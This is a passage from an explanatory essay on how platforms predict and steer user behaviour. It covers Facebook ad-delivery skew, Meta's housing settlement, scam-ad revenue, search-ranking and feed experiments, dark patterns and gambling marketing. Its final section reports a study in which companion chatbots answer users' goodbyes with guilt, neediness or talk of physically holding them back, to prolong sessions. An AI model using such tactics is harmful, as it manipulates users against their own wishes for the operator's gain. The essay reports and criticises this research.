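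Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The ads competed for the same people at the same time, so other advertisers' bids can't explain the differences.

The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions the second time in case people in different places wanted different homes. The white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

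To find out how the skew begins, the researchers also ran ads with pictures made almost completely transparent, so that a person would see only a white square but a computer could still read the image. When they aimed these ads at all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45% men for feminine ones. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

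Budget also affected who saw identical ads, with audiences more than 55% male on very low budgets and less than 45% male on high ones. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show ads to them.

In the job and housing tests, the researchers had told Facebook to reach a broad audience and to get clicks. Facebook pursued clicks by showing each ad mostly to part of that audience. An employer who wanted a wide range of applicants might never find out why some groups didn't apply.

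Ali and colleagues caution that their results apply to their own ads and may not hold for all job or housing ads. The results also don't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong, since men may well click on lumber ads more often. But a woman who never sees an ad can't click on it, so Facebook can't learn from her if its prediction was wrong. The Intercept similarly suggested that women may click on ads for secretarial jobs because Facebook shows them little else.

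Facebook told The Intercept in 2019 that it opposed discrimination "in any form", had already changed its targeting tools, and was exploring further changes.

### The US settlement and what came after it

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing ads and settled with it on the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta let advertisers target people by characteristics such as race and sex, and that its delivery software used such characteristics to decide who saw the ads. Meta agreed to stop using one targeting tool for housing ads, change its delivery system, and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the law. It denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022).

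Meta then built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. While a housing ad runs, the system compares the people who see it with the people who could have seen it, and raises or lowers Meta's bids to make the two more similar. To measure the gap, it adds up the differences between each group's normal share of ad views and its share of this ad's views, then halves the total. If men would normally receive 50% of the ad views in an audience and women the other 50%, but men receive only 40% of a particular ad's views and women 60%, the gap is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points.

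Under the agreement, Meta had to keep this gap to 10 points or less for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex and 81% when measured by estimated race. *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* adds that an outside reviewer would check the results and that a court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

Imana and colleagues tested the system on 36 pairs of ads. They labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that ad. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used ads for other things, such as golf and hair products. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was always above 10 points without the system and below 10 points with it. Most of the gender gaps were already small without the system.

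But the system also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups the researchers compared saw it less. The advertiser paid for the correction, and some of the users it was meant to help didn't benefit. Imana and colleagues got better results for both advertisers and users by simply dividing an ad's budget between groups, so the extra cost appears to be avoidable.

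They also found gaps in the targets. The settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Based on a sample of political ads, they calculated that the target for race would allow Meta to exempt the largest 19% of ads, which could account for 79% of all views. They did not find that Meta had done this.

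Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement doesn't set targets, but it worked less well for them. Without the system, the audience for the hair product ad was 60% to 65% Black. With the system, it was about 43% to 44% Black when the ad had a housing label and 55% to 60% Black when it had a job or credit label. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raised concerns about other areas, including education, insurance and health care.

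European equality bodies have since ruled against Meta over job ads. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and corrected this, as Dotto reported for CNN. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute treated displaying job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta had to provide it without discrimination.

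France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, calling the system indirect discrimination based on sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to explain what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing" its options, NDTV reported.

### Scam ads

With scam ads, the platform's predictions help the paying customer achieve its aim, which harms users and honest advertisers. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents about the problem in an article included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

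Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these alone brought in about $7 billion a year. In a May 2025 presentation, its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

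According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. The auction formula may explain this. If one click leads Meta to raise its estimate of how likely a person is to respond from 1% to 4%, a scammer's bid of 25 cents per click competes as strongly for that person as a $1 bid did before. It could therefore cost scammers less to reach people who are easier to deceive.

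Meta's system predicted clicks, and Meta earned money from the ads that won the auction. Nothing in the documents Reuters described suggests that Meta showed people more scams to prove its predictions right.

Meta also predicts whether an advertiser is committing fraud, but it bans the advertiser only if its automated systems estimate the probability to be at least 95%. Below that threshold, it makes a suspected scammer pay more to win an auction. This policy reduces the number of scam ads that users see, but Meta earns more from each one it shows. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

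Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of its approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that in tests the higher charges led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He said Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 and reduced user reports of them by 58% over 18 months.

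A drop in reports may not mean an equal drop in fraud, since people can stop reporting when their reports lead to no action. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid user reports about scam messages, although these messages were not ads.

According to a second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, Meta had calculated that 19% of its revenue from advertisers in China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024, but Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters also reported that two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate after the November report.

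Honest advertisers may lose out because scammers impersonate well-known brands and bid in the same auctions. Social Media Today argues that the extra bidding must push up ad prices for everyone. This is plausible, but the article infers it from rising prices, which could have other causes. Meta also charges suspected scammers more, which would offset some of the effect by making them easier to outbid.

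### Who loses when ads pay for the service

Lawful ads can also mislead people, and Acemoglu and colleagues built an economic model of the effects on users. In the model, a platform offers entertainment and shows ads for a product that suits only some users. The ads carry real information, but they sometimes make the product look right for people it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users underestimate how often it happens.

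Suppose a face cream suits 30 people in every 100. Its ad impresses all 30, along with 28 of the other 70. A sophisticated user who likes the ad concludes that the cream has a 30 in 58 chance of suiting them, or about 52%. A naive user who likes it thinks the ad impresses only people the cream suits, and so is certain the cream will suit them. If the cream is worth $50 to people it suits and nothing to anyone else, the sophisticated user would pay up to about $26 and the naive user up to $50.

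The seller gains when naive users see more ads, so the platform can earn more by showing them more. Acemoglu and colleagues find that both naive and sophisticated users are worse off when the platform relies on advertising than when it charges a subscription. Naive users buy too much of the product. Sophisticated users aren't fooled by the ads, but they still lose because the seller raises its price to take advantage of naive users' demand.

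In the simplest version of the model, the platform shows so many ads that sophisticated users leave. If it can also offer a paid plan, it keeps them as subscribers and also makes money from the other users. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because ads lead people to see similar products as different, which lets sellers keep prices high. In the model, a tax on digital advertising revenue can make users better off.

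These results hold only if enough users are naive and misjudge ads badly enough. If naive users learn from disappointing purchases, the harm shrinks. The model also doesn't establish how large the losses are in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which the median cost of ads to users was less than 10% of the benefit they got from the service. They infer that the annoyance of seeing ads is probably a small part of the harm, and that more of it may come from higher prices. An experiment that removes ads for some Facebook users would miss the harm from higher prices, because those users still pay the same prices as everyone else.

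## How far can platforms move behaviour, and has any done this?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a platform pushing users toward the behaviour it forecasts so that it can sell the forecasts. Shmueli and Tafti reported none, and later researchers treat the strategy as a possibility. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write that high predictability "may be an objective worth pursuing" for firms that rely on predictions, and add that popular science writers have speculated about it.

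The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no platform has tried. Only the platform and its customer would see the forecasts, the pushes and the accuracy tests, and a customer impressed by the results would have no reason to complain. The public learned of Facebook's loyalty prediction only because a reporter obtained a confidential document. Leaks and lawsuits have since revealed much more about Meta, including its income from scam ads, but apparently nothing of this kind.

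Researchers know more about whether platforms could do it, because they have measured how far platforms can move several kinds of behaviour.

### A measure of influence

Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change what people do its performative power:

P = maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is a change the firm could make to its algorithm, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do after the change. The function dist measures how much the two behaviours differ, and E is the average over random variation.

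Suppose a video site could introduce a recommender that leads Ana to watch ten minutes more a day and Ben ten minutes less. Their average viewing would stay the same, but the site's performative power over them would be at least ten minutes, because the formula counts movement in either direction. The measure therefore suits predict-then-modify, in which a platform pushes some people up and others down. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, define a related measure, the steerability of consumption, as average consumption under one action minus average consumption under another, which would be zero for Ana and Ben.

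The ten minutes are a minimum because another change might move Ana and Ben further. The result also depends on which people, behaviour and changes a researcher chooses to study, so the same company may have a lot of power over clicks and almost none over votes.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little accuracy by steering people instead of learning from existing data. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. Two firms with interchangeable services may have no such power, because people can switch between them.

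### Moving a search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power at Google and Bing without either company's help. They built Powermeter, a browser extension that randomly left each search page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid the ads and shopping boxes. It made these changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and kept the same arrangement if someone repeated a search.

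Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. The first ordinary result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%. The researchers give this relative fall as 42% in their introduction and 44% in their results. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half its clicks.

The losses could be larger on pages with a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2% of the clicks. On these pages, the box alone took 23% of the first result's clicks. The first result lost 66% of its clicks to ads, boxes and a drop of one place combined.

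The researchers chose these changes because of a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and displayed its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The researchers recruited their 85 participants through personal contacts, but the figures probably aren't peculiar to that group, because the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places.

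People's clicks depended on the result as well as its position. Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top of the page than other results did when the extension put them there. People also react if a search engine makes its results much worse. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week for this reason.

Even so, a search engine has enough control over clicks to make some forecasts come true. Suppose it has told a shop that its page will receive 30% of the clicks on certain searches, but the page would receive 43% if it stayed in first place. The search engine could bring the figure down to 30% by moving the page down one place in about two out of three searches. The forecast would then be accurate, but the shop would lose three in ten of its visitors from those searches.

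### Showing people a prediction

A platform can also influence people by telling them what it predicts. Experiments with false predictions are the closest evidence that this can shift their behaviour toward the prediction.

In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people ratings that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give a television programme. The researchers had made some of these ratings too high and others too low. After watching the programme, people gave ratings that leaned toward the false prediction, and larger distortions moved their ratings further. People may have changed their ratings without enjoying the programme any more or less. But a platform that judges its accuracy by users' ratings would record a smaller error either way.

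The dating site OkCupid gave pairs of users a match score, which predicted how well they would get on. In 2014 its co-founder Christian Rudder revealed in a blog post that the site had told some pairs with a score of 30% that their score was 90%. These users sent more first messages than users in 30% pairs who saw their true score. Of the first messages they sent, 17% led to a conversation of at least four messages, compared with 10% in the pairs who saw their true score.

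OkCupid changed its prediction and people followed it, whereas in predict-then-modify the platform keeps its prediction and pushes users toward it. OkCupid also showed the scores to its users rather than selling them to businesses. But its test suggests that genuine scores influence people too. If a high score encourages a couple to keep talking, the site's predictions will look more accurate than they would if nobody had seen them.

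Displayed scores can also affect what people do offline. *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, by Shah and Steinhardt, gives Yelp as an example. Yelp rounds its ratings to the nearest half-star, which let the economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder compare restaurants that had almost the same average but displayed different ratings. They found that an extra half-star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often. Yelp's stars summarise past reviews, but diners use them to predict whether they will enjoy a meal.

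### Moods and votes

Shmueli and Tafti suggest that a platform could make a prediction that someone will be depressed more likely to come true by showing them depressing news and posts. They cite a Facebook experiment as evidence that platforms can do this.

For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics removed some emotional posts from people's news feeds. The experiment covered 689,003 people, including control groups whose feeds lost posts at random. The journal that published the study later printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

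The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. Participants wrote an average of about 180 words that week, so at that pace the difference would amount to one word per person after more than five weeks. The four effects Kramer and his colleagues measured ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. As Pew Research Center (2014) pointed out, even tiny differences are statistically significant in a sample this large.

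Kramer and his colleagues had already argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They calculated that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a reasonable point about public health, but it doesn't show that Facebook could make a particular person depressed. They also measured emotion by counting words, which is an imperfect guide to how people feel.

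Facebook had more success with voting. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

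Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The message without pictures had no detectable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through people's close friends. Effects of this size could decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the message would do little to improve a platform's forecasts of who will vote. If the platform correctly gives each person a 0.8 chance of voting, and then raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, the average squared error of its forecasts falls only from 0.160 to about 0.158.

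The pictures also made people 2.08 percentage points more likely to click the "I Voted" button, more than five times the effect on voting. A platform that measured turnout by clicks on this button would greatly overestimate how many people it had persuaded to vote.

### Political opinions and the feed

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tried several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They put posts in chronological order, showed fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources, and removed political ads. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

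But the algorithm may have influenced people before the experiments began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching an algorithm on can have effects that switching it off doesn't undo. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. People switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable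 change.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This would explain why turning it off changed so little. But only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may differ from other users. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other side. A summary by the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities.

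In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts in the algorithmic X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. People who saw far fewer hostile or antidemocratic political posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States.

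Seeing fewer such posts also made people feel less angry (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by about 4) while they scrolled. In a survey after the experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave some of them one of five alternative feeds, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the feeds reduced the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being.

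*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that 0.03 standard deviations is a small change, but argues that it compares well with similar experiments. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, so a platform that changed its own feed could probably have a larger effect.

A recommender can also prolong the effects of a push after the platform stops it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign against unwanted content. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this effect lasted after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and adjusted their feeds. In Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, drivers in the showcase sample might likewise keep getting tempting notifications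 after the sale, because the software had learned that they respond to them.

### Sales talk and small pushes

Some critics of the technology companies think that other critics exaggerate how far platforms can move behaviour. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow argued that Zuboff and others had taken the industry's sales talk too seriously. Companies that sell ads have every reason to boast about how well they persuade people. Doctorow thought their power came mainly from monopoly. Evgeny Morozov, another critic of the industry, objected in a 2019 review of Zuboff's book that she gave too little weight to ordinary explanations for what the companies do, such as competition for profit.

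The experiments mostly support Doctorow's doubts about persuasion. Gordon and his colleagues found at Facebook that advertisers can easily overestimate how much their ads persuade people if they don't run randomised trials. Powermeter also fits Doctorow's argument about monopoly. A dominant search engine can redirect a large share of clicks by controlling what people see first, without changing what they want.

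One reply, based on Shmueli and Tafti's analysis, is that a platform with an accurate model needs only a small push. But a small push then reduces prediction error only slightly, unless the platform can also make individual users more predictable. In the driver example, if the average prediction were off by 2 minutes instead of 10, closing that gap would reduce the error from 72 to 68. That might still matter to an insurer choosing between two platforms with nearly equal results.

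Small effects add up across people, so 0.39 points of turnout can mean tens of thousands of votes. However, a platform can't reduce its average prediction error by pushing more people equally weakly. It would need to push the same people repeatedly and have the effects accumulate. The feed experiments offer little sign of such accumulation. Six months of altered feeds changed partisan feelings by about as much as one week had in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, although the two teams used different algorithms and slightly different measures.

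These experiments may still underestimate what a platform could do. Most of the researchers treated everyone in a group in much the same way, whereas a reinforcement learning program could adjust its pushes to each person throughout the week. Nobody appears to have published a test of using such a program to bring real users to a predicted level of behaviour.

### Which behaviour moves most

The effects are largest on quick choices people make on the platform itself, and much smaller on voting and on the words people write.

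| Behaviour | What changed it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the first search result | Moving it down one place | From 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Continuing a conversation on a dating site | A false match score of 90% | From 10% to 17% of first messages |
| Rating a television programme | A false predicted rating | Ratings moved toward the prediction |
| Buying and similar responses to ads | A typical Facebook ad campaign | 5% more |
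| Using a phone while driving | Weekly messages comparing drivers | No significant effect |
| Voting | A message with friends' pictures | 0.39 percentage points more |
| Holding certain political opinions | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | About 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Writing positive words | A week with fewer positive posts | About 1 fewer per 1,000 words |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and some pushes were much stronger than others. The messages to drivers were also meant to reduce phone use, not increase it.

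On this evidence, a platform could make a forecast of clicks come true much more easily than a forecast of dangerous driving or depression. Platforms already predict clicks on a vast scale, each time they choose an ad.

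## What harm has been measured in users whose behaviour was changed?

Platforms can influence quick choices, such as clicks, far more easily than votes or moods. People can still lose money and time through these choices, and researchers studying dark patterns, persuasive design and engagement optimisation have measured some of these losses. Most of the companies they studied wanted a sale or more of someone's attention, and were not trying to make a forecast come true. We can therefore learn more from these studies about how much a push can hurt people, and whether the company gains from it, than about pushing people toward a prediction.

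### Dark patterns that sell

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built software that visited about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and went as far as the checkout. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) reports that they found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11.1% of those visited. On 183 sites the messages were deceptive, such as a countdown timer for an offer that did not end when the timer ran out. The software read only text, so it would have missed tricks that rely on colour or layout.

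The crawl measured how common dark patterns were in 2019, but not whether they worked. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2022), a presentation for California's privacy regulator, University of Chicago law professor Lior Strahilevitz pointed out that their popularity suggests they work but doesn't prove it. He and Jamie Luguri had tested whether they work on large samples of American adults, weighted to resemble the online population.

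In the main experiment in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, participants first spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves. The researchers then told them they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. A control group could simply accept or decline. People who saw the mild design could accept at once, but to decline they had to click "Other options" and then confirm that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive design also made people wait through several pages about identity theft, and ended with a confusingly worded question.

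About 11% of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild design and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. A higher monthly price made little difference. People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild design.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the participants believed they were spending their own money, but the researchers never charged them and explained the experiment afterwards. The experiment therefore measured unwanted sign-ups rather than financial losses. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues also used an imaginary shop, which sold one product. Every dark pattern they tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse.

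Being on guard doesn't seem to protect people very well. In a 2025 paper, Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues asked people to choose the most private settings they could on a mock video-streaming site. Many understood the task but still gave away information when the site used obstruction, confusing wording or preselected options.

The best evidence from real purchases comes from a 2015 test at StubHub, a ticket resale site, which Thomas Blake, Steven Tadelis and two colleagues analysed. StubHub showed some visitors the full price from the start and others a lower price, with the fees added at checkout. Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more, buying more tickets and more expensive ones. Some of them may have been happy with their seats, so the extra spending may not all be harm, but it directly benefited the seller.

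None of these designs depended on a forecast about a particular person, but they could make a forecast about a whole group come true. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 11% of participants took the protection plan on a neutral page, and 26% took it under the mild design. If a platform had told a business customer to expect 26%, it could have made that forecast correct by switching from the neutral page to the mild design.

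### Do sellers lose by it?

A seller that tricks people into subscribing might lose money later if they cancel, complain or stop trusting it. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one did not cause a comparable backlash. A seller could therefore use the mild design to more than double its sign-ups without annoying many people.

People can also be slow to cancel subscriptions they no longer want. The economists Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces someone's card, the subscriber usually has to enter new details to keep the service, and cancellations rose sharply at that point. Many people had apparently been paying for something they no longer wanted. The economists estimated that this inattention raised the services' revenue by 14% to more than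 200%, compared with what fully attentive subscribers would have paid.

The largest American case concerned Amazon Prime, which offers faster delivery, video and other benefits for $15 a month or $139 a year. In a 2023 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people without their knowledge or consent and had made it difficult to cancel. According to the complaint, Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

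Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. It must also end the contested enrolment and cancellation practices. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the penalty was the largest ever in a case about breaking an FTC rule, and Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. An Amazon spokesperson said the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*).

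The refunds give a rough idea of the harm to individuals. To qualify, a subscriber must have joined through one of the contested pages, or tried and failed to cancel online, between June 2019 and June 2025. They must also have used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period. The original settlement capped refunds at $51, less than four months' fees. A revised order raised the cap to $200, or about 13 months' fees. Amazon had paid more than $845 million by September 2026, and payments will continue until April 2027.

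The lawsuit does not seem to have driven many people away from Prime. About 196 million people in the United States lived in households with Prime in March 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. The same report gives Amazon's subscription revenue as $12.2 billion, which matches the second quarter of 2025. If so, the $2.5 billion settlement amounts to about a fifth of one quarter's subscription revenue. This doesn't establish that the contested pages were profitable, because most subscribers presumably wanted Prime and we don't know how many would have joined through clearer pages.

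### Designing for habit

Persuasive design grew out of the work of B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist who founded Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998. According to his behaviour model, a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt are present at the same time. A notification is a prompt, and a one-tap reply button increases ability by making replies easier. In 2007, students in one of Fogg's courses built Facebook apps that attracted millions of users within ten weeks.

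Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* (2014) turned similar ideas into a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. On a photo app, someone might see a notification, open the app, sometimes find that friends have liked a picture, and then post another one. The new post leads to more notifications, which restart the cycle. An unpredictable reward works better, for much the same reason that people keep playing slot machines.

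Fogg and Eyal wrote for designers and did not measure harm. Their techniques can also help people floss or exercise, and Fogg's 2003 book on persuasive technology had a chapter on ethics. The damage from a habit is clearest when each repetition costs money, as in gambling.

### Gambling companies that predict their users

Sky Betting and Gaming, a British company, used records of how people gambled to predict what they would do next. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*, one of its "propensity models" estimated how likely people who bet on sports before matches were to start betting during them. The marketing team could then encourage those who seemed most receptive. Other models predicted which bingo players would try side games, or identified unusually active users so that the company could send them better offers.

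A gambling operator's income from a user is the money that user loses. A model that predicts which users will be most valuable to the operator therefore also roughly predicts which users will lose the most.

A gambler known in court as RTM sued the company over its treatment of him between 2017 and 2019. According to Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre*, he argued that the company gathered extensive information about him and used it to target him with marketing he "could not handle". He said this led him to gamble more and lose more than he otherwise would have.

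In January 2025 the High Court in London ruled in RTM's favour. He had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent to cookies, data processing and marketing, but the judge held that his consent was legally insufficient because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the person clearly indicated agreement, and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and it doesn't matter whether that particular person was vulnerable. The court also held that the judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. It sent the case back to the High Court.

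RTM's case has therefore not established how much of his loss the marketing caused. A randomised trial in Australia gives better evidence. Philip Newall, of the University of Bristol, and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 regular bettors, asking some to opt out of direct marketing from gambling companies while the others kept receiving it. Over two weeks, those who opted out placed about a fifth fewer bets, spent over a quarter less and reported fewer short-term harms. However, the trial was short and tested direct marketing in general, not messages targeted using a prediction model.

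Sky Betting's models come closer to predict-then-modify than anything else in this research. Encouraging someone to bet during matches after predicting that they will makes the prediction more likely to come true. But the marketing team wanted more bets rather than accurate forecasts. If someone rated unlikely to bet during matches started doing so, the company would gain, whereas a platform trying to prove its accuracy would have a reason to discourage them. The company also used the predictions itself, so there was no outside business customer to mislead.

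### Chatbots that don't want you to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many sell subscriptions or show ads, so they profit from longer visits. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the chatbots reply when someone says goodbye.

The researchers tested six apps 200 times each. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted hurt. In some replies, the chatbot described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, the wellness app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies,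 so companies can evidently avoid them.

The audit can't show whether the companies intended this. A language model might have learned clingy goodbyes from its training text, and users write many of the characters on some of these apps.

De Freitas and his colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

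| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

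Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

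The measured harm is small, at most about 80 extra seconds. Losing that much time every day would add up to about eight hours a year, but people might learn to ignore the trick.

Longer daily use could do more harm. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But they chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more, so this pattern doesn't prove that longer use caused the harm.

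The tactics can also hurt the companies that use them. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. The "one more thing" reply seems to work better for a company, because it kept people longest and only 4% of those who stayed reacted negatively. However, the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they quit.

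These chatbots push people away from a predicted behaviour. A goodbye is a very good sign that a user is about to leave, and the chatbot tries to stop them. If the company had sold a forecast of when each user would log off, its chatbot's attempts to keep them would have made that forecast less accurate.

### What people click and what they want

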